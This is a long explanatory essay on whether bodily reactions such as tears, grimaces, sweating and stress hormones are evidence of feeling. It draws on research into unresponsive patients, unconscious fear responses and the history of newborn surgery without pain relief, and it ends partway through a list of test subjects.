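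In cognitive motor dissociation, a patient shows no response to commands at the bedside, but their brain activity changes as it would if the patient were following the commands. In later versions of the test, patients imagined an activity for 30 seconds, rested and then repeated it, which requires enough memory and attention to keep going. A brain response like this, like a squeeze of the hand under anaesthesia, is much better evidence of awareness than a tear.

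The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), included 353 adults at six centres in several countries. Staff first examined each patient with a standard scale that tests responses to sound, sight, touch and speech. Within seven days, each patient also had a functional MRI scan, which tracks blood flow in the brain, or an EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. About a third had both. Tasks during the brain tests included imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. The examiners did not know the results of the brain tests, and computers did most of the analysis to limit bias.

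| Result of the bedside examination | Patients | Followed commands on MRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or unresponsive wakefulness | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, with no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Responded to commands or spoke intelligibly | 112 | 43 (38%) |

In the first two groups combined, 60 of 241 patients (25%) had cognitive motor dissociation, which was the study's main result. Hawkins applies this one-in-four figure to unresponsive wakefulness, but the rate among patients with no outward sign of awareness was one in five. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for all such patients, because the people in the study had survived long enough to reach a specialist centre and the rate varied from 2% to 45% between centres.

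The last row of the table shows that 62% of the patients who visibly followed commands or spoke had no response on the brain tests. If the tests miss the same share of patients with hidden awareness and never give a false positive, a negative result multiplies the odds that a patient can follow commands by 0.62, which would lower a probability of 50% only to about 38%. Hawkins describes a woman who failed a similar test, later recovered, and said that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

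The tests can also give false positives. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, rebuilt ten published EEG tests and ran them on recordings from hospital patients to whom nobody had given a command. Seven tests gave a positive result for at most 6.9% of the patients, and the other three for 14% to 23%. One of those three treated several measurements from the same command as independent, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. After the team corrected this, the test's false-positive rate in a new group of patients fell from 22.9% to 0.8%, and it still detected 93% of the sessions in which stroke patients were imagining a movement.

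Bodien and colleagues cite the uncorrected version of that test among the EEG methods their centres had tried on healthy volunteers, so some of their 60 positive results may be false, though most probably are not. Hawkins reports an earlier study of unresponsive patients with recent injuries in which, a year later, those with cognitive motor dissociation were over four times as likely as the rest to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day. Random errors would not predict recovery. Less brain damage might explain both the positive test and the recovery, but a less damaged brain is also more likely to be conscious.

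### Reading a cry or a still face

Perhaps one in five patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness can follow a command, so a doctor can no longer dismiss a patient's crying because of that diagnosis alone. This raises the prior probability that the patient is conscious, but it doesn't make the crying stronger evidence of consciousness.

Some evidence suggests that grimacing becomes more common with awareness. *New Behavioral Signs of Consciousness in Patients with Severe Brain Injuries* describes a study of 85 patients in which painful stimulation increased grimacing in every group, but patients in unresponsive wakefulness grimaced less often than those in a minimally conscious state. However, more of the unresponsive patients had a breathing tube in the neck, which may have limited their facial movement. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing how often patients with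 and without cognitive motor dissociation grimace during the same procedure.

Stillness is just as hard to interpret. Sixty of the patients who failed to follow commands at the bedside followed them in their brain activity. Paralysis or stiff muscles can prevent someone from reacting to pain, and Wade and Hanrahan accept that a patient who shows no pain behaviour may still be in pain.

Following a command does not prove that a patient can feel pain. Graham argues that patients with cognitive motor dissociation probably can, and that activity in the brain network associated with the unpleasantness of pain would be good evidence that they can. His conclusion is reasonable because most people who can follow a command can also feel pain, but an injury might spare one ability and damage the other.

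Hawkins recommends that doctors strongly consider pain relief for every patient with a disorder of consciousness, whatever brain tests show. Wade and Hanrahan want staff to minimize painful procedures even when the patient does not react. The main drawback of pain relief is that strong painkillers and sedatives can make a patient less alert, which may slow rehabilitation and hide signs of returning awareness.

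It would be better to ask the patient. Some people have answered yes-or-no questions about their lives from inside a scanner by imagining one activity for yes and another for no. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes unresponsive patients in intensive care who raised and lowered the frequency of a beeping tone through EEG electrodes on the scalp. Jan Claassen, who led the study, calls the device "only a first step", but a later version might let a doctor ask a crying patient whether anything hurts. This would not work for a patient who feels pain but does not understand the question.

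## Fear responses in people who report no fear

Healthy adults offer the best test of whether a fearful-looking reaction can occur without fear, because they can say whether a picture of a snake frightened them while instruments record how their bodies reacted. LeDoux points out that people can respond verbally or nonverbally to something they are conscious of, but only nonverbally to something they are not conscious of. He therefore considers verbal report the best measure of consciousness, though an imperfect one.

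Most of these experiments record one or more of three responses. Skin conductance rises when a person sweats. The startle reflex, a blink at a sudden noise, becomes stronger when a person is under threat. Brain scans show activity in the amygdala, a region deep in each side of the brain that helps set off defensive reactions such as a racing heart.

### Threatening pictures that people do not notice

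Researchers usually hide a picture by backward masking. They show a spider or an angry face, often for 10 to 50 thousandths of a second, and immediately replace it with another image, such as a grey pattern. If the timing is right, people report seeing only the second image, called the mask. *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli* (2021) credits the psychologists Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares with the first report of "unconscious anxiety" produced this way. People with phobias showed a bodily reaction to masked pictures of what they feared.

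In *Peripheral physiological responses to subliminally presented negative affective stimuli*, Van der Ploeg, Brosschot and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of healthy people. Each study compared a subliminal unpleasant stimulus with a harmless one presented in the same way, so the presentation itself could not explain a difference. The unpleasant stimulus produced a significantly larger bodily response in 41% of the comparisons. This is far more than chance would produce, but most comparisons found no significant increase. The effect was clearest for sweating in response to pictures that people had learned to associate with something unpleasant, and for blood pressure after stimuli that were unpleasant in themselves.

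Someone who reacts to a picture without noticing it may still feel a moment of unease and not know what caused it. To show that the reaction occurred without fear, a researcher must also ask how the person felt, with a question sensitive enough to detect a slight or brief feeling.

Some participants may also see more of the picture than the researcher assumes, a problem known as residual awareness. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, note that a picture shown for 33 milliseconds can be invisible to one person and clearly visible to another. A participant may also notice a long, slim object without recognising a snake, and will seem to have seen nothing if the researcher asks only about snakes. Others may see the picture but forget it before anyone asks.

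### Faces in the blind field

People with blindsight respond to things they say they cannot see, so researchers can test them without using very brief pictures. In 2009 Marco Tamietto and colleagues studied two people who had lost sight in one half of the visual field after brain damage. The researchers showed happy and fearful faces in the blind half and recorded tiny movements of the patients' faces. Happy faces activated a muscle used in smiling, and fearful faces activated one used in frowning. The patients' pupils also widened more for fearful faces. Pictures of bodies in happy or fearful postures had similar effects, so the patients were not simply copying a face.

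Alan Pegna and colleagues had reported a more severe case in 2005. Strokes had destroyed the patient's visual cortex on both sides, and he could not tell a circle from a square. When he had to guess whether a face was angry or happy, he did better than chance. Emotional faces also activated his right amygdala more than neutral ones did.

These results are good evidence that the brain can detect a fearful face and start a bodily response without ordinary sight. They are weaker evidence that the response is unfelt, because some people with blindsight say they have a vague sense that something happened. A few patients with unusual injuries may also not be representative, and a slight frown is a much milder reaction than terror.

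### Whether people can learn a threat without knowing it

In a typical experiment on fear conditioning, one picture comes just before a mild electric shock and another never does. Participants soon start to sweat more at the first picture. To test whether this learning requires awareness, researchers hide the pictures or distract the participants so that they do not notice which picture predicts the shock.

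Mertens and Engelhard found 41 such studies, 25 of which concluded that people could learn the threat without awareness, at least under some conditions. They then checked each study for four weaknesses.

| Weakness | How it can produce a misleading result | Studies affected |
|---|---|---|
| Poor masking | Some participants notice the picture or what it predicts | 17 (41%) |
| Poor test of awareness | Participants who know what predicts the shock count as unaware | 20 (49%) |
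| Flexible analysis | Researchers can choose among several measures and ways of scoring them | 15 (37%) |
| Predictable order of trials | Participants can anticipate a shock without recognising the picture | 38 (93%) |

The order of trials matters because researchers usually avoid long runs of shocks, which makes a shock more likely after a trial without one. The participant may then begin to sweat in anticipation. This looks like a response to the hidden picture even if the participant has learned nothing about it.

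Strict definitions of awareness can cause a similar error. In one experiment, participants rated on a 100-point scale how strongly they expected a shock, and the researchers classified 8 out of 10 as unaware. A more lenient rule for counting someone as aware would have classified only 4 as unaware. Awareness tests are also unreliable. Even with a sensible cut-off, some people score low by bad luck, so a group chosen for its low scores will include people whose scores understate what they know. Mertens and Engelhard recommend a second, independent test of awareness.

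The better studies were less likely to report learning without awareness. The 30 studies with usable figures gave a medium-sized average effect (0.49 standard deviations), but this fell to 0.33 after a correction for about ten studies that seemed to be missing from the literature, probably because their results were negative. If an effect is real, most significant p-values should also be well below 0.05, but only 9 of the 20 were below 0.025. Mertens and Engelhard conclude that there is no convincing evidence that people can learn a threat without awareness.

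One of the two people who rated the studies' quality already knew the results, which could have biased the ratings. But the pattern of p-values, which does not depend on those ratings, supports the same conclusion.

Later experiments have not settled the question. In *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026) hid nothing from volunteers but made the rule that predicted a loud noise hard to notice. Volunteers heard a word for an animal or a piece of clothing and then felt a vibration on one hand. For some, an animal word was followed by a neutral sound if the vibration was on the left hand and by a loud noise if it was on the right. In interviews afterwards, 50 people could describe the rule and 31 could not. Electrodes on the scalp detected signs of learning only in the 50 who could. But these electrodes mainly pick up activity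 in the cortex, so they could have missed learning in the amygdala.

*Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* (2023) reports the opposite result. The 28 participants in one experiment could not say which way hidden striped patterns were tilted, and their guesses were right only 48% of the time. They still sweated more at the pattern that came before a shock. The effect appeared with broad stripes but not with fine ones. The guessing test is a good check for residual awareness, but other laboratories would need to repeat the result before it could outweigh the weaknesses that Mertens and Engelhard found.

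Which bodily response researchers measure may also matter. In *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014) found that only the 16 participants who knew which cue predicted the shock learned to sweat in response to that cue, while conditioning of the startle reflex did not require this knowledge. If that is right, sweating is better evidence than startle that a person knows a shock is coming. But Mertens and Engelhard found no general difference between skin conductance, which measures sweating, and other measures, and none of the studies they reviewed had directly compared the measures in a statistical test.

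Mertens and Engelhard's review strongly challenges the claim that people learn new threats without awareness. It excludes experiments using masked pictures of things that people already fear, though residual awareness could affect those too. It also does not cover blindsight. In the most useful experiments for separating bodily responses from fear, researchers show people the feared animal in full view and ask how afraid they are, which avoids the problem of hidden pictures.

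### Comparing bodily responses with reported fear

In *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau (2019) studied 31 people with a strong fear of at least one animal. Before the brain scan, the participants rated their fear of 30 kinds of animal, including snakes, cockroaches and rabbits. In the scanner, they saw 3,600 pictures of these animals and of household and other manufactured objects, while electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance.

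Animals that people rated as more frightening tended to produce more sweating, but the correlation was modest (0.43), and fear ratings accounted for about 19% of the variation in sweating between animals. Participants reported some fear of the animal shown in 59% of the trials, but sweating rose measurably in only 28%. Even if every rise occurred with a feared animal, there was no measurable rise in more than half of the trials with feared animals. A dry hand is therefore weak evidence that someone is unafraid of an animal, although a brief photograph may not have frightened participants as the real animal would.

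The team then trained one computer program to predict the fear ratings from brain activity and another to predict sweating. The amygdala and parts of the insula, which helps to monitor the body, were better at predicting sweating. Several areas at the front of the brain, including part of the middle frontal gyrus, were better at predicting reported fear. The two patterns of brain activity overlapped. In 12 new participants, the program trained on sweating predicted fear ratings better than chance, but the program trained on fear ratings could not predict sweating.

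The experiment does not prove that felt fear arises at the front of the brain. People rated each kind of animal once, in advance, so a program could predict the ratings partly by recognising snakes and spiders. A later paper by some of the same researchers notes that activity in certain visual areas seems to predict a fearful person's ratings even when it is recorded from people who are not afraid. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues also acknowledge that the frontal areas contribute to attention and memory. The experiment better supports the conclusion that sweating and reported fear have partly different causes than any conclusion about where either originates.

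Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues describe a study in which researchers electrically stimulated the amygdala in nine patients. Stronger stimulation produced stronger bodily responses across the group, but only one patient reported fear or anxiety. People with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain can still feel afraid in some situations. Both findings come from few patients, but together they suggest that amygdala activity is neither enough for felt fear nor always necessary for it.

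### Changing the response without changing the fear

Another approach is to weaken the bodily response and see whether the fear weakens too. In *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018) tried this with 17 people who were very afraid of at least two animals. A computer randomly chose one of these animals as the target and kept another for comparison.

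The treatment relied on the pattern of activity that a picture of the target animal produces in visual parts of the brain. The researchers worked out this pattern mostly from scans of 29 other people. On five days, each participant lay in the scanner and tried to make a disc on the screen grow, knowing only that a larger disc meant more money. The disc grew whenever their brain activity resembled the pattern for the target animal. The treatment therefore paired that pattern with a reward, although the participants did not know that it involved the animal. The experimenters did not know which animal was the target either. When the participants had to choose between the two animals at the end, they were right 47% of the time, about the same as guessing.

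Afterwards, pictures of the target animal produced less sweating and less amygdala activity, but responses to the comparison animal did not change. The researchers wrote that it may be more correct to call these "threat" responses than measures of felt fear.

In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (2024), Cushing, Lau and colleagues repeated the approach with people diagnosed with at least two animal phobias. They had planned to test 30 people, but the pandemic left them with 18 for the main analysis. This time the participants also rated their fear after every picture in the tests before and after treatment.

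| | Strong fears, 2018 | Diagnosed phobias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 17 | 18 |
| Amygdala response to the target animal | Fell | Fell |
| Sweating at the target animal | Fell | Could not be tested |
| Reported fear of the target animal | No change, according to Cushing and colleagues | No significant change |

The trial could not test the treatment's effect on sweating because the nine people with complete recordings did not sweat noticeably more at the feared animals even before treatment. Reported fear of the target animal rose slightly, from 3.63 to 3.87, and the 95% confidence interval allows for a fall of no more than 0.13 points. The small sample alone therefore does not explain the lack of a significant change in reported fear of photographs, though the treatment might still affect fear of a real spider.

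The evidence that the treatment caused the fall in amygdala activity is weaker. Activity fell by 0.60 units for the target and by 0.43 for the comparison animal, and after treatment the two responses were almost the same. Much of the fall may have come from seeing the pictures a second time. The cause matters less for the question of whether bodily responses track fear, because the amygdala responded less to an animal that people could plainly see and said they were just as afraid of.

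A brain stimulation experiment separated bodily responses from the expectation of threat, which is related to fear but distinct from it. *Stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2022) describes volunteers who learned to expect something unpleasant and then learned that it no longer came. When it returned without warning, those who had earlier received a weak current through the scalp expected further threats as strongly as the others did, but their amygdala-dependent responses returned much less strongly.

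### The dispute between LeDoux and Fanselow

For decades LeDoux studied how rats learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and he helped make the amygdala famous as the brain's fear centre. He now thinks this description was a mistake. When a person or a rat meets a threat, one set of circuits non-consciously raises the heart rate and makes the body freeze or flee. The feeling of fear, if there is one, comes from other circuits that work in parallel. He would use "fear" only for the feeling and call the rest "threat responses" and "defensive circuits".

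LeDoux argues that a researcher who calls a rat's freezing "fear" has assumed what the rat feels. He and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine have also argued that confusing defensive behavior with the feeling of fear may have held back treatments for anxiety, because researchers looked for drugs that calm defensive responses while patients wanted to feel less afraid.

In a 2018 paper whose title warns of "a return to the psychiatric dark ages", Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington defended the older view that fear is one integrated state, which evolved to protect animals from danger. On this view, a central system produces the freezing, the bodily changes and the feeling together, so each is evidence of the others. They worry that LeDoux's framework would reduce the study of fear to what people say about themselves. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues summarise part of the case for the older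 view as evidence that reported fear is highly correlated with bodily responses, especially in the amygdala.

Fanselow and Pennington can accept that some parts of this state sometimes occur without the others. A person can hold still while terrified, and a drug can slow the heart without affecting the rest. If a single system has several outputs, something may block or alter one of them, so a weak correlation between sweating and reported fear does not prove that there are two systems. They could also say that the central system includes more than the amygdala, which would explain why people without a working amygdala can still be afraid.

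The stimulation study is harder to explain if a single system produces both fear and bodily threat responses, because stimulating the amygdala produced bodily responses in the whole group but a feeling in only one patient. Perhaps the current was too weak or too local to set off the full state. The neurofeedback trials also fit LeDoux's view better, but the samples were small, and a single system could produce the same result if the treatment weakened only one output. The evidence favours LeDoux on the narrower point that bodily threat responses can change without a matching change in reported fear, but it does not yet show that the two have separate origins.

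A rat may freeze when it hears a tone that used to come before a shock. On LeDoux's view, the freezing shows that the rat's brain has detected a threat. The rat may also feel some form of "rat fear", but the feeling does not cause the freezing, and a rat that felt nothing could freeze in the same way. If so, freezing or fleeing is very weak evidence that an animal can feel fear, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. LeDoux would look instead for behaviour that, in people, depends on conscious control.

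Fanselow takes freezing as evidence of a central state of fear. Rats have an amygdala and other defensive circuits much like those of humans, so if people feel this state, rats probably feel some form of it too. The argument is weaker for an insect that flies from a shadow, because its brain is organised very differently. Even for rats, the argument depends on the shared circuits being enough to produce a feeling without the parts of the human brain that rats lack.

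The disagreement matters less if we already know that an animal can feel fear and want to know whether it is afraid now. Two parallel sets of circuits can still respond to the same danger. If a horse can feel fear, bolting from a loud bang would therefore be reasonable evidence that it is afraid, even if LeDoux is right that the feeling does not cause the bolting.

If Fanselow is right, a drug that makes a frightened rat freeze less is a promising treatment for a frightened person. If LeDoux is right, the drug may steady the patient's pulse without reducing the fear, so researchers would have to ask patients how they feel to tell whether it worked.

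## Newborn infants whose reactions to surgery were dismissed as reflexes

Into the 1980s, doctors operated on many newborn babies, especially premature ones, with little or no pain relief. They gave the babies a muscle relaxant, sometimes with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. The relaxant kept the babies still, so like adults who wake while paralysed, they could not have shown pain by moving. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, a 2017 review, cites a report that 77% of newborns having surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart received a relaxant alone or with nitrous oxide.

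Doctors disagreed about how common it was to operate on newborns with little or no anaesthetic. The Los Angeles Times had stated that, until recently, almost all premature babies had surgery without any. In the newspaper's *Search for Relief From Pain* (1991), the assistant director of an infant care unit in California called this statement "totally baseless". But Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, a review first published in 1987, described minimal or no anaesthesia as widespread, even though textbooks advised against it. Practice probably varied a good deal between hospitals.

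### Why doctors withheld pain relief

Doubts about infant pain go back at least to the nineteenth century. *Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces them from 1890 to 1950 among psychologists, paediatricians and members of the child study movement. A historical review quoted by the science news site IFLScience holds Charles Darwin partly responsible, because he saw infants' expressions as reflex actions strengthened by habit. In *Why it's so hard to treat pain in infants* (Guynup, 2021), the Oxford paediatrician Fiona Moultrie says that doctors in the 1980s still assumed most of what infants did was "just reflexes".

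Early researchers who pricked newborns with pins reported that the babies moved their whole bodies instead of pulling the limb away. They concluded that the cortex played no part in the reaction, and that the babies neither felt the pain nor knew where it was. Anand and Hickey reply that in other studies, newborns most often pulled the limb away. In a later study, 124 healthy newborns were pricked in the leg, and they bent their limbs and also grimaced, cried or both.

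Another argument was that a newborn's nerves are unfinished, because many fibres still lack an insulating sheath of myelin. Anand and Hickey point out that adult pain fibres have only a thin sheath or none at all. Signals travel more slowly without the sheath, but they have a shorter distance to travel in a baby. They add that nerve fibres from the thalamus connect to the cortex between 20 and 24 weeks of pregnancy, well before most premature babies are born.

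Some doctors also thought that pain mattered little if the baby would not remember it. But a person can suffer during an operation and forget it afterwards, as some adults under anaesthesia apparently do.

Doctors also worried about the drugs. *Fetal Pain*, a review published in October 2026, reports that many clinicians withheld pain relief because of the risks of opioids, not because they had evidence that newborns were insensitive. The concern was reasonable, since opioids can slow or stop breathing, but a 1981 study had already found that premature babies could safely receive the opioid fentanyl during surgery. Fear of the drugs and doubt about newborns' pain probably reinforced each other, because a doctor who doubts that a baby feels pain has little reason to accept any risk to prevent it.

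Pain was easier to overlook in babies who could not flinch or cry normally. Kanwaljeet Anand told the Los Angeles Times in 1987 that premature babies may have too little muscle tone to flinch and that a tube in the throat can silence their crying.

### The fentanyl trial

Anand began by measuring how newborns' bodies responded to surgery. For his Oxford thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia in the human newborn* (1985), he took blood from 29 babies before their operations and several times over the next day. Their hormone levels changed more than adults' did, but for a shorter time. According to Bernard Becker Medical Library's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* (2019), the size of the response surprised him.

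Anand and colleagues then tested whether better anaesthesia would reduce babies' stress response to surgery. *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987) describes 16 premature babies who needed surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received nitrous oxide and curare, a muscle relaxant. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl.

The babies who did not receive fentanyl had a much stronger stress response. Their adrenaline, noradrenaline and blood sugar rose more. On the second and third days after surgery, their urine contained more of a substance that muscle releases as it breaks down. They also had more circulatory and metabolic problems. According to the 2017 review, the babies given fentanyl also needed less help from a ventilator.

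With eight babies in each group, the trial could detect large differences in hormones but could not show precisely how much fentanyl improved recovery. Anand and colleagues therefore wrote only that preventing the stress response "may be associated with" a better outcome. Two other randomised trials in the thesis gave similar results. In one, 36 newborns had general surgery with or without the anaesthetic halothane, and in the other, 13 had heart surgery with or without a high dose of fentanyl.

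None of these trials showed that the babies had felt pain. Opioids dampen reactions to harm even in rats whose spinal cords have been cut off from their brains, so fentanyl could have reduced the stress response whether or not the babies felt anything. The fentanyl trial did show that surgery under light anaesthesia put a severe strain on the body, and that an available drug could prevent much of it.

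### What Anand and Hickey concluded

In their review, Anand and Hickey combined these trials with evidence about nerves, hormones and behaviour. They noted, for example, that a newborn's heart speeds up in response to a painful stimulus but slows down when something harmless catches the baby's attention. The faster pulse is therefore not a reaction to just any stimulus.

The strongest evidence came from circumcision, which doctors often performed without anaesthetic. In one controlled study, 90% of circumcised babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours afterwards, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies. A similar study found no such change in babies who had received a local anaesthetic. These babies were less irritable over the next two days and easier to calm than those circumcised without it. Woolf's decerebrate rats, by contrast, went back to grooming as soon as the painful stimulus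 stopped. A change that lasts for a day is harder to dismiss as a brief reflex, though continuing signals from the wound might produce some of it without any feeling.

Anand and Hickey said that none of their data could show whether newborns experience pain as older children and adults do, but they concluded that "humane considerations should apply as forcefully" to newborns as to anyone else in a similar situation. Later writers often credit this work with proving that babies feel pain, which is more than Anand and Hickey claimed.

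Anand's colleagues were lukewarm about his research at first. Newspapers then accused "disgraceful doctors" of operating on babies without anaesthesia, and later printed apologies. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics said that doctors could now give newborns anaesthesia and pain relief safely during surgery. Guynup reports that by the 1990s doctors understood that anaesthesia improved the results of major operations.

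Practice changed more slowly for smaller procedures. Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015), in *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, cite a review which found that newborns in intensive care had an average of 11 painful procedures a day and that 60% of the babies received no painkilling drugs.

### Why the response counted for more than a plant's

Wounded thale cress also produces hormones throughout the plant, and ether can stop a plant from responding, much as fentanyl reduced the babies' stress response. If those facts are weak evidence that plants feel pain, it may seem inconsistent to treat the babies' hormones as serious evidence that they felt pain.

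The case for pain is stronger in a newborn than in a plant mostly because of what else we know about the newborn. Its injury signals travel along the same kinds of nerve as an adult's, towards the same parts of the brain. Adults with this nervous system report severe pain if a surgeon cuts them while they are awake and without pain relief. Like causes should have like effects, so a newborn is far more likely than a plant to feel pain even before we consider how either reacts to injury. It remains more likely even if a stress response is only modest evidence of pain in both.

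The prior probability that a human can feel pain should depend on how far the nervous system has developed, since an embryo a few days old is human but has no nerves. It should be lower for a baby born at 24 weeks than for one born at full term. Many doctors were confident that babies felt nothing because their nervous systems were immature, but that immaturity only justified uncertainty.

The trials also gave doctors who still doubted that premature babies feel pain a reason to use fentanyl, which seemed to help the babies recover. A gardener has no comparable reason to anaesthetise a Mimosa before pruning it.

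The two possible mistakes also had very different consequences. If doctors gave fentanyl to a baby who could feel nothing, they exposed it to side effects they could manage during an operation with a ventilator at hand. If they withheld it from a baby who could feel pain, the baby might feel the whole operation while unable to move or cry, and would also go through the stress response.

### Brain responses to a pinprick

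Brain scans later let researchers test the old claim that the cortex plays no part in a newborn's reactions. Goksan and colleagues scanned ten healthy babies, aged one to six days, and ten adults while pressing a pinprick device against the foot with varying force.

The adults mostly described the feeling as pricking or sharp. Twenty brain regions became more active in the adults, and 18 of them did in the babies too. The 18 included the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, whose activity in adults closely follows how unpleasant a pain feels.

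The babies also seemed more sensitive. The strongest force used on the babies, a quarter of the adult maximum, activated 14% of the brain in babies but less than 1% in adults. Every level of force made the babies pull the leg away, but the adults never did.

The amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex were active only in the adults. The orbitofrontal cortex helps people judge how good or bad something is. Goksan and colleagues suggest that newborns may not experience everything adults find unpleasant about pain, such as the fear that comes with it.

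These results are strong evidence against the idea that injury signals never reach a newborn's cortex. They are weaker evidence about what the baby feels, because the same brain region can have several functions. For instance, the pinprick also activated the babies' auditory cortex, which doesn't mean that they heard it. Goksan and colleagues call any inference about subjective pain "highly speculative", but argue that it becomes stronger the more closely a baby's brain activity resembles that of adults who can describe their pain.

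### Sugar and the calm face

Nurses often put a little sugar solution in a baby's mouth before a painful procedure because it makes babies cry and grimace less. In 2010 Rebeccah Slater and colleagues tested whether the sugar also reduced the brain's response. They randomly gave 59 newborns in London either sugar solution or sterile water two minutes before a heel prick needed for a blood test. Neither the staff nor the parents knew which one each baby had received.

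| Measure | Sugar (20 babies) | Water (24 babies) |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain score, based on behaviour and physiology | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Babies whose expression did not change | 7 (35%) | 0 |
| Average pain-related brain activity on EEG | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The sugar clearly reduced the babies' grimacing, but it did not significantly change the brain response or the reflex that pulls the leg away. Slater and colleagues concluded that doctors should not take the lower pain scores as evidence of pain relief.

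The result does not prove that sugar leaves pain unchanged. The groups were so small that the trial could have missed a fairly large reduction in brain activity. The EEG signal may also show mainly that the brain has detected an injury, in which case sugar could make the injury less unpleasant without changing the signal. *Nociception and the neonatal brain*, a 2019 review, describes a study in which sugar reduced crying and heart rate but not the change in blood volume in the brain, but another EEG study found a weaker response at the front of the head.

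A calm face is poor evidence that a baby is comfortable. Doctors once discounted babies' grimaces because they might be reflexes, but a pain score that relies heavily on grimaces can give them too much weight and miss pain in a baby whose face is still.

### What remains uncertain

Researchers still disagree about whether the youngest babies feel pain. *Synchronous brain activity in newborn infants and their mothers*, a study plan published in July 2026, treats it as known that even premature infants feel and remember pain. Jones, Batalle and colleagues (2025), in *Differential maturation of the brain networks*, are much less sure. They used scans of 372 sleeping babies, between 26 and 42 weeks after the start of pregnancy, to measure how closely activity in 12 pain-related brain regions was linked, and compared the babies with 98 adults.

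| Network | Main role in adult pain | When its links reached adult levels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Locating the pain and judging its strength | 34 to 36 weeks |
| Affective | Making the pain unpleasant | 36 to 38 weeks |
| Cognitive | Interpreting and controlling the pain | Still incomplete at full term |

Jones and colleagues infer that premature babies can register an injury but are less able to find it unpleasant, and may not be consciously aware of it. This inference depends on the view that consciousness requires the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, whose links were the last to develop. If Merker is right that the brainstem can support experience, their late development would not show that premature babies feel nothing. The scans also recorded the babies' brains at rest, not their response to pain, and only 16 of the babies were younger than 34 weeks.

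The case for giving newborns fentanyl during surgery does not automatically extend to weeks on a ventilator. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates*, published in August 2026, describes the only multi-hospital randomised trial of a continuous fentanyl drip in ventilated preterm babies. The drip lowered pain scores during procedures in the first three days but had no effect on prolonged pain from the ventilator, and more of the babies who received it still needed the ventilator after a week. A review of 23 trials found that opioids probably make little or no difference to how long babies need a ventilator or how many die.

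Babies who undergo many painful procedures tend to show more differences in brain development later. Pain may contribute to these differences, but the sickest babies need the most procedures, and their illness could also affect the brain.

Doctors are still testing pain relief for routine procedures. *Intranasal fentanyl to reduce pain intensity associated with retinopathy of prematurity screening*, a trial plan from July 2026, describes giving premature babies either fentanyl or salt water through the nose before a painful eye examination. Researchers will compare the babies' pain scores, crying and levels of the stress hormone cortisol. If fentanyl lowers all three, doctors will know that it calms the babies' reactions, but they will need other evidence to tell how much less the examination hurts.

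## What the cases have in common and which responses are better evidence

In each case, the body has a process that could produce the response whether or not anyone feels anything. Conclusions about feeling therefore have to rest mostly on other evidence, such as a patient's own report or what we know about the brain.

| Response | What produces it | Is there feeling? | Conclusion that does not follow |
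|---|---|---|---|
| Mimosa folds its leaves | Ions and water leave cells in the joints | Unknown, with no good evidence for it | The plant can feel |
| Polygraph pen jumps while connected to a leaf | Probably moisture, drying gel or a loose electrode | Unknown, with no good evidence for it | The plant sensed a threat |
| Sponge contracts | Chemical signals between cells | Unknown, with no good evidence for it | The sponge can feel |
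| Headless frog wipes off acid | Circuits in the spinal cord | Probably absent | The frog feels the acid |
| Decerebrate rat cries out and licks a wound | Circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord | Disputed | The rat is in pain |
| Patient sheds tears during surgery | Dry eyes, pooled tears or autonomic nerves | Present in some patients | The patient is awake |
| Person with pseudobulbar affect sobs | Faulty control of crying circuits in the brainstem | Present, but often not sadness | The person is sad |
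| Unresponsive patient grimaces | Possibly a brainstem reflex | Unknown in most patients | The patient is in pain, or the patient feels nothing |
| Person sweats at a picture of a snake | Threat circuits and autonomic nerves | Present, but perhaps not fear | The person is afraid |
| Newborn grimaces and releases stress hormones | Nerves and brain regions much like an adult's | Probably present | The baby feels nothing |

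With the plants and the sponge, the mistake is to conclude that the organism can feel at all. With the surgical patient, the mistake is to conclude that someone who can feel is feeling something at that moment, and with the sobbing or sweating person, it is to name the wrong feeling. Doctors who operated on newborns without pain relief made the opposite mistake, treating the possibility that a reaction was a reflex as evidence that the baby felt nothing.

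### A test that uses subjects assumed to feel nothing

Mason and Lavery use cases like these to test proposed signs of sentience. Before researchers count a response as evidence that a fish can feel pain, they should ask whether subjects that presumably feel nothing can produce it too. The test uses four kinds of subject, whose initials spell "S.P.U.D.":

- plants and protozoa, which are single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium*
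- spinal cords cut off from the brain
- decerebrate mammals and birds
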